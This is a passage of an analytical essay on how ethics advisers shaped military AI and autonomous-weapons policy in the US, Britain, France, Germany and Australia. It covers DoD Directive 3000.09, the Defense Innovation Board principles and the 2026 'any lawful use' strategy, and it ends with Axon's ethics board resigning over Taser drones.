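The Office of Naval Research paid for a broader study, *Autonomous Military Robotics*, by three academics at California Polytechnic State University. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) wrote that their purpose was "not to encumber research" on military robots but to guide it responsibly. They also hoped to prevent a public backlash like the one against genetically modified food. They already considered deployment likely because Congress had called for a third of deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015.

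They considered a moratorium on research and rejected it, because most of the dangers did not seem imminent and ethicists could study them while engineers built the robots. Their main recommendations were to:

- test robots rigorously and introduce them gradually
- aim for robots that obey the laws of war at least as well as soldiers do, not for perfect ones
- disclose more about military robotics to the public
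- clarify who is legally responsible when a robot causes an accident
- consider interim limits, such as using lethal robots only inside a defined "kill box", letting them target only machines and weapons, or giving them only non-lethal weapons

This is sensible advice, and some of it would have restricted what the Navy could deploy. The report also criticized the Pentagon for never using the word "ethics" in its 2007 plan for unmanned systems. The researchers consulted Peter Asaro, Noel Sharkey and Robert Sparrow, who later in 2009 helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns against autonomous weapons. A press release, the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group's *Ethics Report on Autonomous Military Robots Released* (2009), names Asaro, a philosopher, as one of three consultants, and the report thanks Sharkey and Sparrow for discussions.

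Citing Sharkey, Lin and colleagues warned that defence organizations might use ethicists like themselves as cover, pointing to them as a reason to proceed while doing nothing about the risks. They thought it would be "readily apparent" if the military ignored its experts, and suggested measuring its commitment by how much it spent on ethics research.

An organization's spending on ethics advice doesn't show how much of that advice it follows. It is also hard to tell whether an organization ignored advice as general as "test the robots rigorously", because it may have planned to do that anyway.

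### Looking for traces in Directive 3000.09

Any influence from the two projects would most likely appear in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) calls the first version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first policy announcement by any country on fully autonomous weapons. The 2012 directive's main text never mentions ethics, and neither project is among its eight references.

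The directive resembles the advice in some ways. It exempts certain defensive weapons from its strictest review, but only if they do not select humans as targets, which is close to Lin and colleagues' suggestion that robots should target only machines. But John Canning, a Navy engineer whom Lin and colleagues thank and cite, had been promoting the same idea for several years, so the directive's drafters could easily have got it from inside the Navy.

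The directive also requires "rigorous" testing, as Lin and colleagues had recommended. Their phrase for a gradual introduction, "crawl-walk-run", came from the Pentagon's 2007 plan, so on this point they were repeating the department's own view.

The two projects may still have influenced the drafters through talks and conversations. Scharre (2023), who led the working group behind the 2012 directive, could judge this better than outsiders. But based on the public evidence, the directive would probably have looked much the same without the two projects. The same caution applies to outside critics, since Human Rights Watch published its report calling for a ban only two days before the directive appeared, too late to affect the content much.

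### A self-review with a veto

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 version, contains a serious review process. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Such a weapon must pass two reviews unless an exemption applies.

1. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, examine the design. They check, for example, that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, that the weapon stays within limits of time and area, and that a credible plan for testing exists.
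2. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The reviewers check that tests and training have shown that the weapon works as intended under realistic conditions.
3. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages.

If the officials withhold approval, the directive's flow chart ends with the instruction "Do not develop or field the system." Formally, this is as binding as a refusal by a medical institutional review board. The reviewers can also see classified records that the department would never show an outside ethicist.

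The three senior reviewers are not independent of the department, however. All of them help run it, and one oversees its weapons purchases. A working group advises them, but every member must be a government employee or on active military duty, so the group has no outside member, unlike an institutional review board.

The review also covers fewer weapons than its title suggests. A system counts as semi-autonomous if an operator chooses the individual targets or specific groups of targets, even if software finds them, ranks them and guides the missile. Semi-autonomous systems are exempt from the senior review, as are some human-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles, provided they fire only at objects such as incoming missiles.

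The department can waive the requirements in cases of "urgent military need". Under the 2012 version, it could not waive the legal review. The 2023 text drops that explicit exception, although a separate passage still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews.

Supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons have read these rules differently. Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, calls the 2012 directive "tantamount to a quasi-moratorium" on certain lethal robots. Gubrud (2012), in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, reads it as presuming that the United States will develop, deploy and use autonomous weapons. Gubrud is closer to the text, which sets conditions for approval but bans no class of weapon. Arkin could still have been right about the directive's effect if its reviews were so demanding that nobody sought approval.

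The public record doesn't settle this. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. When campaigners asked about the review at a briefing in January 2023, an official declined to discuss individual systems. The armed services may have had nothing to submit, they may have designed their weapons to qualify for exemptions, or the reviews may have taken place in secret. In the first two cases, the directive might have discouraged some projects, but outsiders can't tell how many. Congress has since required periodic reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, so its members may learn more than the public.

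### Five principles for military AI

The Pentagon's best-known ethics advice came from the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, including technology executives and scientists, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The department's leaders asked the board for AI principles in July 2018. Google had recently said it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, after its employees protested. The department needed technology companies' help, so it had a practical reason to show that it took ethics seriously.

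The board consulted for 15 months, much longer than most corporate reviews take. It talked to more than 100 experts, held public listening sessions at universities, invited written comments and tested draft principles in an exercise with officials. On 31 October 2019 it approved five principles, and Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted them in a memorandum dated 21 February 2020.

Commentators often describe the adoption as nearly verbatim. It was close, but several of the changes made the commitments looser.

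| Principle | The board's version (2019) | The department's version (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People remain responsible for the development, deployment, use and outcomes of AI | Personnel use judgment and "care" and remain responsible for development, deployment and use |
| Equitable | Avoid unintended bias that would inadvertently harm people | "Minimize unintended bias" |
| Traceable | Technical experts understand the systems, with auditable methods and data | "Relevant personnel" understand them, with auditable methods and data |
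| Reliable | Test safety, security and robustness within a defined area of use | Test safety, security and effectiveness within defined uses |
| Governable | Detect and avoid unintended harm or disruption; allow people or an automatic mechanism to shut down systems that escalate or misbehave | Detect and avoid "unintended consequences"; be able to shut down systems that show "unintended behavior" |

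The most important deletion is probably "outcomes". The board's wording would have kept someone responsible for what an AI system did, as well as for the decision to use it. The department may have thought its version already covered this, and commanders remain answerable under the laws of war either way. But the word directly addressed the hardest question about autonomous weapons, which is who is responsible for unexpected results.

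Neither version of the principles rules out any weapon or use. An autonomous drone that hunts people could satisfy all five principles if the department tested it well, understood how it worked and could switch it off. The lack of prohibitions helped make the principles acceptable to the department, but it also limited what they could achieve.

### What the principles changed

The clearest early changes were in staffing. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which then led the department's AI work, hired a head of AI ethics policy and ran a pilot course to train staff from different teams as "Responsible AI Champions". In June 2022 the department published its Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which turned the principles into tasks for named offices in areas such as governance, testing, buying and training.

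Parts of the Pentagon changed how they bought AI. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, published guidelines in 2021 with questions for project teams at the planning, development and deployment stages. It tried them on projects including health prediction and underwater vehicles. But in June 2023 the Government Accountability Office reported that the Pentagon still had no department-wide guidance on buying AI. Later that year, the Pentagon released a voluntary toolkit for checking projects against the principles.

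For weapons, the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09 made consistency with the principles a condition of approval. Before development, senior reviewers must now verify that the builders have plans to ensure consistency with the principles and the 2022 implementation plan. Before fielding, they must verify that the weapon's use will be consistent with both. The directive also requires the department's AI and research chiefs to write "concrete, testable requirements" for implementing the principles. Testers need such requirements because they can't directly test whether a missile is "responsible", as they can measure how quickly an operator shuts it down.

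The revision did not make the rules much stricter. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) gives the department's view that "the core of the directive remains unchanged". Breaking Defense reports that the text grew from 15 pages to 24, and that the additions included the principles, the flow chart and the working group but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

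The principles changed some of the department's procedures, but their effect on AI systems is harder to find. There is no well-documented public case of the department stopping, delaying or redesigning a system because it conflicted with one of the principles. Such cases may exist in classified files, and engineers may have built better systems because they knew in advance the questions they would be asked. But the department had good reason to publicize any unclassified success.

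In early 2021 a new defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, dismissed the members of the department's advisory boards, including the Defense Innovation Board, and suspended the boards' work during a general review. He was mainly responding to late appointments by the outgoing Trump administration, not to anything the board had written about AI. While suspended, the board could no longer check independently whether the department was following its AI principles, and it had no power to enforce them even when active. It resumed work the following year.

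### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy for the department, which the administration now calls the Department of War. The strategy does not mention the five principles. Its goals are to make the armed forces "AI-first", remove bureaucratic barriers and put new commercial models into use quickly. Its passage on "Responsible AI" rejects what it calls utopian idealism. It directs officials to avoid models with ideological tuning and to write "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services within 180 days. The same month, the department merged the Defense Innovation Board into another advisory board.

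The department does not appear to have formally withdrawn the principles. They remain in the 2023 directive, which has more force than a speech or a web page. Reviewers of autonomous weapons that need senior approval must therefore still consider them unless someone amends or waives the directive. The principles have no equivalent protection for AI used in intelligence analysis, logistics or office work, because the directive applies only to weapon systems. For these uses they rest mainly on the 2020 memorandum and the 2022 plan, which both depend on leaders who want to carry them out.

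The pressure for speed continued later in 2026. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reports that in June President Trump directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. In July, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued that the push to put AI into weapons had exposed disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means, and that the department should update its definitions. By December the department was planning an Autonomous Warfare Command. An internal memo setting near-term deadlines for the command came exactly two months after Hegseth proposed it, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The command would presumably want more of the weapons that the senior review covers, so the review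 may soon matter more than ever.

### The argument over "any lawful use"

The department defends the change partly on grounds of speed. In its strategy, it argues that moving too slowly is more dangerous than using imperfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that does not always do what its users intend. If China fields a capable system two years before the United States does, American soldiers may die because worksheets delayed their own department. Long reviews can also leave civilians without protection that a delayed system might have provided, a harm ethicists sometimes overlook. Arkin made a similar argument about robots that obey the laws of war better than people do.

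Officials also argue that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can easily change a software supplier's terms of service. This is a strong argument, particularly if the supplier could cut off a system during a war.

Critics reply that the law leaves too much open. The laws of war require forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, but they don't specify how often a recognition system may be wrong or how thoroughly engineers must test it. The principles were meant to fill some of that gap. Surveillance law also predates AI tools that can combine scattered records into a detailed picture of someone's life. The government's own lawyers would often decide what is lawful, and they can keep their reasoning secret.

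In February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions on its AI model Claude, which barred its use for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the decision in court. The Pentagon said it had no interest in using AI for illegal mass surveillance but would not accept a supplier's veto.

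Both sides sometimes confuse adopting an "any lawful use" clause with leaving out the principles. The clause limits what a supplier can forbid, but the department can still set stricter rules for itself. It could consistently refuse to let Anthropic ban a weapon while requiring its own testers to show that the weapon was reliable and easy to switch off. The authority argument therefore supports the clause much better than it supports leaving out the principles. Only the argument about speed applies directly to the principles, and its strength depends on how much time they add, which the department has not published.

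The department also seems to have been reducing its own checks. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office that oversees operational testing of weapons to 46 people, about half its previous size. He said this would remove duplication and save money. The directive relies on that office to judge whether autonomous weapons have passed realistic tests, and half the staff seems unlikely to check a growing number of AI weapons equally well.

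### Memoranda, directives and laws

The principles came out of a long consultation and had prominent authors and the support of two administrations, yet a change of leadership was enough to sideline them. Because one defense secretary had adopted them by memorandum, a later one could write a strategy without them, and he did not need to repeal anything, dispute the board's findings or explain which principle was wrong. Officials who had built careers around the old policy could see what their new leaders wanted.

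A directive is somewhat harder to ignore than a principle, since someone who neglects a principle may only have interpreted it differently. The directive gives particular officials duties at particular stages of a project, so skipping the senior review breaks a rule. The deputy secretary can still waive the review, and the department can rewrite the whole directive. Congress gave the genome project's ethics programme firmer support by fixing its share of the budget in law, but this did not protect its advisers either.

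Congress has given Directive 3000.09 a little of the same protection. The defence authorization act for 2024 requires the department to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The law does not require the department to keep the principles or the senior review, but it would be hard to drop either quietly.

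## Did defence ethics panels in Britain, France, Germany and Australia have more effect?

Britain set up a panel solely for AI ethics, whereas the Pentagon got its AI principles from a board that advised on innovation in general. Stephen Lovegrove, then the top civil servant at the Ministry of Defence, told the panel's first meeting in March 2021 that it was meant to be a "permanent and ongoing source of scrutiny". The panel visibly shaped Britain's principles for military AI, but there is no public evidence that it changed any weapon, and the ministry has since replaced it.

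### How the British panel worked

Under its terms of reference, the panel was to give the Ministry of Defence "expert advice, scrutiny and challenge" on principles, policies and frameworks, but not on individual weapons or software. It had no authority to make decisions. Outside experts joined by invitation only and served alongside four senior officials, including the ministry's chief scientific adviser and a deputy chief of the defence staff.

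The chair called the meetings, decided whether a conflict of interest ruled a member out, and was responsible for advising ministers on AI ethics policy. Ministers would therefore hear the panel's views mainly through an official whose department was keen to use AI. Lovegrove chaired the first meeting as Permanent Secretary. The Ministry of Defence lists the Second Permanent Secretary, one rank lower, as chair on its web page about the panel.

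The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, a ministry team, drafted the ethical principles that the panel reviewed. It was also the panel's secretariat, so it supplied the members' briefings and evidence and took the minutes. Members received their papers at least 48 hours before a meeting. They could talk publicly about military AI in general terms but not about the details of their discussions.

Under the terms, members were expected to give about two hours per quarter. The panel held its eleventh meeting in December 2025, so if each meeting lasted two hours, a member who attended all of them spent 22 hours in meetings over nearly five years. Members also commented on documents between meetings, but this was still little time for a subject the ministry thought could "alter everything the department does".

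The panel's main strength was the seniority of the officials. A professor could object to a sentence in a draft policy in front of the people who could delete it, an opportunity most outside critics of military AI never get.

### What the members asked for

The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel* lists 15 participants in the minutes of the panel's first meeting. Five were from the ministry. The other ten included several professors, an executive from the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, a researcher on exchange at the Pentagon's AI centre, and Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that campaigns for limits on weapons. Such a mixed panel was unlikely to agree on everything.

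By then the ministry had spent over a year consulting more than 120 people from more than 80 organizations and had drafted five principles. Officials asked the panel detailed questions about the wording, such as whether "explainability" or "understanding" was the stricter requirement, but not whether Britain should put AI in weapons.

The ministry published its final principles in June 2022 in a policy called *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. Comparing them with the minutes shows unusually clearly what a defence ethics panel changed.

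| Draft principle, March 2021 | Members' main comments | Published principle, June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity | Unclear, and overlaps with the laws of war; focus instead on whether using AI is justified | Human-centricity: assess good and bad effects on people over the system's whole life |
| Accountability | Don't confuse it with responsibility; make human control a separate principle | Responsibility: make clear which people are responsible for a system and how they control it |
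| Explainability and understanding | Describe what different uses would require | Understanding: the relevant people must understand the system and its outputs |
| Bias and harm mitigation | Too much about bias, and too narrow an idea of harm | Bias and harm mitigation: reduce the risk of unexpected or unintended biases and harms |
| Reliability | Leave out "trust", which is hard to measure | Reliability: systems must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure |

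The ministry renamed three of the five principles, mostly in line with the members' comments. Mariarosaria Taddeo, an Oxford philosopher, had argued that moral responsibility should underpin accountability. Merel Ekelhof, the researcher at the Pentagon's AI centre, wanted the principles to cover a system's whole life cycle, and the published human-centricity principle does. The ministry also kept a reference to accountability for a system's outcomes, although the Pentagon had cut the word "outcomes" from its own principles.

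The five principles did not fully meet some requests. Human control is not a separate principle. Nick Colosimo of BAE Systems had asked for limits on the likelihood and severity of failure that would depend on the military need for the system, but the principles contain none. They also omit the suggestion about whether using AI is justified at all, which would have come closest to letting reviewers reject a project.

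The dated draft, recorded objections and revised text are better evidence of influence than most ethics reviews leave. They don't prove that the panel caused every change, because the ministry was also working with the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, and other people it consulted may have made the same points. But at the end of the meeting the ministry committed to revising the principles in light of the members' comments, and it arranged a second meeting for 26 March. It now writes that the panel's expertise "underpinned" the principles, which is broadly believable but slightly overstated, since the ministry had written a draft before the panel first met.

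The panel's influence did not always make the principles stricter. Moyes wanted the ministry to consider a wider range of harms, while Ekelhof thought the draft read too much like a list of burdens and should present the principles as enabling effective and ethical AI. Dapo Akande, an international lawyer, was content for the principles to borrow from the laws of war as long as they did not hold the ministry to a lower standard. Nobody in the published minutes asks for a ban on any kind of weapon, but the ministry blacked out several comments before releasing the minutes.

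### From principles to rules

In November 2024 the ministry turned the principles into internal rules called JSP 936, or *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. The rules apply to all the ministry's AI, from office software to weapons. Project teams must assess ethical risks against the five principles, and each major part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. Riskier projects need approval from more senior people, sometimes ministers.

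The panel had at least an indirect effect on these rules, since its comments helped shape the principles that project teams now have to apply. It is much harder to say whether the rules are stricter than they would have been without the panel. The ministry would have needed some way to apply its principles anyway, and armed forces already had safety and legal reviews to build on.

There is no public case in which the panel's advice stopped or delayed a particular system or changed its design. This is unsurprising, because the panel reviews only general policies and has no opportunity to object to a particular weapon.

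The panel's limited time is a reasonable argument for starting with general rules. It met at most once a quarter, so it might have examined four systems a year, whereas a good rule can affect hundreds. But limited time is a less convincing reason never to look at a system, since a few difficult cases would have shown the members whether their principles worked in practice.

### The argument over the minutes

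At first the ministry planned to publish little about the panel. Under the terms of reference, it would disclose the panel's membership and keep minutes. It would not publish the minutes, but anyone could request them under freedom of information law. At the first meeting, officials said they would announce the panel's existence at a time "to be determined".

Drone Wars UK, a group that campaigns against armed drones, made a freedom of information request for the panel's papers. In 2023 a House of Lords committee considered the subject in an inquiry into AI in weapon systems. Taddeo, a member of the panel, told the committee that members had mainly commented on drafts. This is strong first-hand evidence of how the panel worked, and the minutes of its first meeting support it.

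The committee's report, *Proceed with Caution* (December 2023), recommended that the ministry publish the panel's papers and widen the panel's remit to cover how the armed forces applied ethics in practice. The ministry later put the terms of reference, membership and minutes online. But its web page still describes the panel's subject as principles, policies and frameworks, so the ministry seems to have accepted the advice on openness more fully than the advice on the remit.

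Members of this panel criticized the draft in some detail, even though they knew from the start that a freedom of information request might expose their comments. Advisers may still speak more freely in private, as officials sometimes argue when they defend keeping minutes private. But outsiders can use published minutes to compare what the members requested with what the ministry did, which they can't do from the ministry's one-word summary, "underpinned".

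### What replaced the panel

At the December 2025 meeting, members asked to meet more often. According to Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, the ministry has instead replaced the panel with the AI Expert Advisory Group. The new group had not met by November 2026.

For most of 2026 the ministry seems to have had no working panel of outside advisers on AI ethics, which counts as "reviewers removed" on the scale of uptake, at least for now. The ministry may be replacing the old panel because it wants more technical expertise now that it has moved from writing principles to applying them, and the new panel could turn out to be stronger.

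The gap came at a bad time, because in 2025 the government pledged more than a billion pounds to the Digital Targeting Web, a project to link the sensors that find targets with the people who choose which to attack and the weapons that hit them. According to *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, from the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London, the government committed to producing a basic working version in 2026 and delivering the system in 2027.

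The project's core team adopted the principle that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". The UK Defence Journal reports that Robert Tollast, Noah Sylvia and Matthew Savill criticized this principle in RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*. They argue that legal reviews and technical checks add steps to the process of choosing targets, so they cannot speed it up. The paper had support from Fujitsu, Leonardo, Systematic and Thales. All four sell technology to armed forces, and the principle the paper criticizes would presumably suit their industry.

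The project team's principle has a more charitable reading. Lawyers might agree before a battle which kinds of target are acceptable in which areas, and software could block any strike close to a hospital. This could be faster than telephoning London about each target. If the team only wants to speed up existing checks, its aim is sensible, and many lives could depend on it.

But the principle as written doesn't allow for a check that ends with someone deciding to wait. Sometimes a lawyer needs another hour, or another drone has to look at a building, and the right result is a slower strike or none. The old panel was fairly good at spotting this kind of wording. At its first meeting, the ministry's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, objected to the phrase "where reasonably possible" because it could cover so many outcomes.

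Staff might feel pressure to rush their checks because of the number of targets involved. Tollast and colleagues quote a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day. If a person spent ten minutes checking each one, the work would take 500 hours a day, or about 63 people on eight-hour shifts. If each check took one minute, 7 people could do it. These checking times are invented, but any army that wants thousands of targets a day will have to hire many more reviewers, automate much of the checking or accept very short reviews.

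Recent experience suggests that short reviews of military targets are dangerous. Drone Wars UK quotes a Bloomberg investigation of the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Officials told Bloomberg that staff had reassessed more than a thousand potential targets within days, work that had taken weeks or months in earlier wars. The strike does not prove that speed caused the error, and a long review would still miss some targeting mistakes, but it is a good reason to ask what a faster process leaves out.

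### The ministry's position

In the Ministry of Defence's *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), written for companies that might supply the system, one requirement is that "humans need to remain in the loop". In its example, AI ranks the targets, and human operators then validate the results and make sure they comply with the rules of engagement. Parliament's science and technology office, POST, describes a similar example in which human "deciders" at a headquarters confirm a threat from enemy drones.

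In the document, the ministry also tells companies to "design for machine-speed operations". Even the sentence about humans is poorly drafted. It describes them as "augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions", when the ministry almost certainly meant that the AI should do the augmenting. An ethics adviser should have caught a requirement that, read literally, takes the decision away from the person.

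It will also be technically easy to leave people out of targeting decisions. In RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), Tollast and colleagues describe a drone that investigates something a satellite has detected and instantly sends the coordinates to an artillery unit, with no human involved. They expect humans to keep making many of these decisions, because false radio signals can fool the sensors and a mistaken strike can kill civilians or waste scarce ammunition. Commanders therefore have practical reasons to want some of the checks that ethicists ask for.

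Britain's 2022 policy on autonomous weapons requires "context-appropriate human involvement" when a weapon selects and attacks targets. According to *Financial Times* reporting quoted in *Lethal strikes without human approval* (2026), some officials want to make that involvement optional after rapid advances in drone warfare. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, said there must always be a human in the loop but indicated that machines might make targeting decisions in exceptional circumstances.

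The policy rules out a weapon with no human involvement at any stage of its life, so Drone Wars UK goes a little too far in calling the ministry's claims about AI weapons "vague to the point of meaninglessness", as quoted by Computer Weekly. But "context-appropriate" could describe anything from a soldier approving each shot to an engineer setting limits months earlier. At the 2021 meeting, Moyes asked the ministry to explain what similar phrases in the draft principles would mean for different uses. If the published policy had included that explanation, officials would find it harder to loosen the requirement without openly changing it.

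### Three other models

France, Germany and Australia also got ethics advice on military AI. A minister sponsored it in France, a manufacturer in Germany and a defence science agency in Australia.

| Country | Who commissioned the work | Main advice | What became policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | The defence ministry | Changes to draft principles | Five principles in 2022, and rules for applying them in 2024 |
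| France | The defence minister | Reject fully autonomous lethal weapons; allow partly autonomous ones under conditions | France keeps to this distinction, having already rejected fully autonomous weapons |
| Germany | Airbus and a research institute | Build ethics and human control into a combat aircraft system from the start | No binding rule traceable to the forum |
| Australia | Defence scientists and partner organizations | Practical tools for assessing each project | None on publication; the method was not official policy |

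France's armed forces minister, Florence Parly, announced the Defence Ethics Committee in April 2019. It began work in January 2020 under Bernard Pêcheur, a senior judge, with 18 members, including military officers, lawyers, scientists and philosophers. The committee received a more direct question than the British panel did. Its opinion on autonomy in lethal weapons, published in April 2021, rejected some forms of autonomy.

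The committee defined a fully autonomous weapon as one that could change its own operating rules beyond the limits set for it and decide to attack without any assessment by the military command. It advised France to give up such weapons because they would break the chain of command and remove human control over the use of force. It accepted weapons with only some autonomous functions, provided that commanders set their limits and the weapons could not change their own mission. It also wanted France to continue research so that the country could defend itself against enemies with fewer scruples.

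How much the committee ruled out depends heavily on the first definition. If a commander sends a drone to patrol a ten-kilometre square for an hour and attack any tank it recognizes, the Pentagon would call it an autonomous weapon because it picks its own targets. Under the French definition it is only partly autonomous, because it stays within the commander's limits. The committee rejected weapons that can change their own orders, which few armed forces would want.

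The refusal was not new either, since Parly had said in the speech announcing the committee that France would not build killer robots. The committee made her promise more precise, and French diplomats have since argued at the United Nations for banning weapons that operate completely outside human control and regulating other autonomous weapons. The committee did contribute to policy, perhaps more than the British panel did, but this does not show that it persuaded France to drop a weapon it had planned to build.

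Germany's best-known effort was a forum on the responsible use of new technologies in the Future Combat Air System. Airbus, which hoped to build the system, set up the forum in 2019 with the Fraunhofer Institute for Communication, Information Processing and Ergonomics. France, Germany and Spain planned the system as a new fighter aircraft that would fly with a group of drones from about 2040, all linked by a shared data network. At the forum, researchers, officials and people from outside the defence industry discussed how to keep humans in control of the system.

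Ethicists could talk to engineers about two decades before the aircraft was due to fly, when changing the design would cost relatively little. The participants worked through a checklist for trustworthy AI from the European Commission's expert group, whose guidelines Thomas Metzinger had criticized for losing their red lines. Engineers also worked on a demonstrator in which an operator uses AI to find possible targets in sensor images. It lets people test whether an operator understands and questions the software's suggestions, which is more useful than another statement that humans must stay in control.

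The forum was weak because Airbus had a large commercial interest in the aircraft, and because the discussion was about how to build it responsibly rather than whether to build it. Germany's governing parties had already rejected weapons beyond human control in their 2018 coalition agreement, so the forum's support for human control did not change German policy. Any influence would have to be in the aircraft's design, but nobody has built the aircraft, so outsiders can't compare versions. The partner countries' long disputes over who should build the fighter have probably affected the project far more than the ethicists have.

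Australia's *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (2021) grew out of a workshop in Canberra in 2019. The Defence Science and Technology Group, which does research for the armed forces, organized it with the air force and a government-backed research centre on autonomous systems. More than 100 people from 45 organizations took part. Kate Devitt, Michael Gan, Jason Scholz and Robert Bolia then sorted their concerns under five questions:

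- Who is responsible for the AI?
- How do people control it?
- How can they trust it?
- How can they use it lawfully?
- How do they record what it does?

These questions are close to the British and American principles, but the Australian team explained in more detail how to use them. A project manager would start with a short checklist about the military setting, the decisions the AI would support and the people who would work with it. The project team would then fill in a risk matrix, a table listing each ethical risk, its likely consequences, the planned remedy and the person responsible. For the riskiest projects, a contractor would also write a full plan showing how it would meet its legal and ethical duties as the work went on.

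The matrix is valuable because it creates a record. If a team writes that its software may mistake ambulances for troop carriers and names an engineer to fix this by June, a later reviewer can ask the engineer what happened. The British principles alone create no such record, although the risk assessments under JSP 936 may now do so.

The Australian report carried a notice that it did not represent government policy, so no project manager had to use the method. Researchers later tried it on an imagined command-and-control system. This showed that a team could fill in the forms, but not that doing so would change a real product. Australia's effort gave engineers the most practical instructions of the four countries' but had the least official force. The British ministry could require its project teams to do something similar under its existing rules, but no one could tell whether the completed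 assessments had altered a weapon unless the ministry let outsiders see some of them.

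## What happens when a company's own ethics advisers say no?

Defence ethics panels mostly advised on general rules, so they seldom had to tell their sponsor to drop a particular system, but some companies' advisers have done so. The most useful case is Axon, the American company that makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras. It acted on its ethics board's objection to one product in 2019 and overrode the board's objection to another in 2022.

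### Face recognition on body cameras

Axon set up its AI ethics board in 2018 with experts on AI, privacy, civil liberties and policing. Axon could lawfully ignore the board's advice but, unlike the British defence ministry with its panel, did not run its secretariat. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, staffed the board, ran its meetings and published its conclusions, according to the centre's *Leading producer of police body cameras agrees to keep face recognition off*. The board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) includes a four-step method for weighing a product's benefits and costs, and an argument against unnecessary limits on what the board may comment on.

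That report mainly covered face recognition, which would let an officer's camera match a passer-by to a police photograph. After a year of meetings and research, the members concluded that the technology was not reliable enough for body cameras and worked less well for some races and genders. They urged Axon to commit to not developing it. Axon agreed to this and to the board's other recommendations, according to the Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board*.

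By the standards of the field, this is good evidence of influence, because the board published its objection and Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, publicly accepted its conclusions. But Axon gave up little. It was not selling cameras that could match faces, so it had nothing to withdraw, and cities had started to ban police use of the technology. Xconomy's *As Cities Ban Face Recognition, Body-Cam Firm Axon Also Nixes It* describes the decision as "for the time being", and both the company and the board expected to reconsider it as the technology improved.

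### Taser drones

More than a year before the 2022 dispute, Axon told the board about an idea for a drone armed with a Taser. Police would use it only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun, so it might save lives. The members feared that police would misuse it, use force more often and do the most harm in communities they already policed heavily. In spring 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 to advise against even a limited pilot. The members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls a responsible pilot would need and began a public report, as nine of them explain in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022).

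On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later, Smith announced a much larger plan than the one the board had rejected. *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings* (Barrett, 2022) describes the plan. Schools would keep drones in ceiling cases resembling smoke detectors. When a teacher pressed a panic button, a trained pilot would fly one to the gunman and fire up to four Taser darts, or ram him if the darts failed. Cameras around the school would stream live video, although the board had warned Axon for years against real-time, persistent surveillance.

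The board had never considered drones as an answer to mass shootings. Barry Friedman, a law professor and the board's former chair, says he begged Smith to consult the members before going public, as the board's operating principles required. Smith defended the announcement as a way to start a public conversation. He said in an interview that he had been "catastrophically disappointed" by the police in Uvalde, who waited more than an hour before confronting the gunman (Balsamo, 2022, *Company halts plans for Taser drone*).

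By 6 June nine members had resigned and Smith had paused the project. Most accounts give the board 12 members, although the Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022) counts 13. Only eight members had voted against the pilot, so at least one of those who resigned had not. That person may have objected to the school plan itself or to how Axon announced it, both of which the resigning members complained about.

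The resignations probably caused the pause, or at least determined its timing. The board's private vote and its pleas in the days before the announcement had not deterred Smith, but he paused the project within days of the public dispute. Axon gave up little by pausing. Friedman pointed out that even on the company's own best timeline, nothing would have been ready for a couple of years.

### Axon after the resignations

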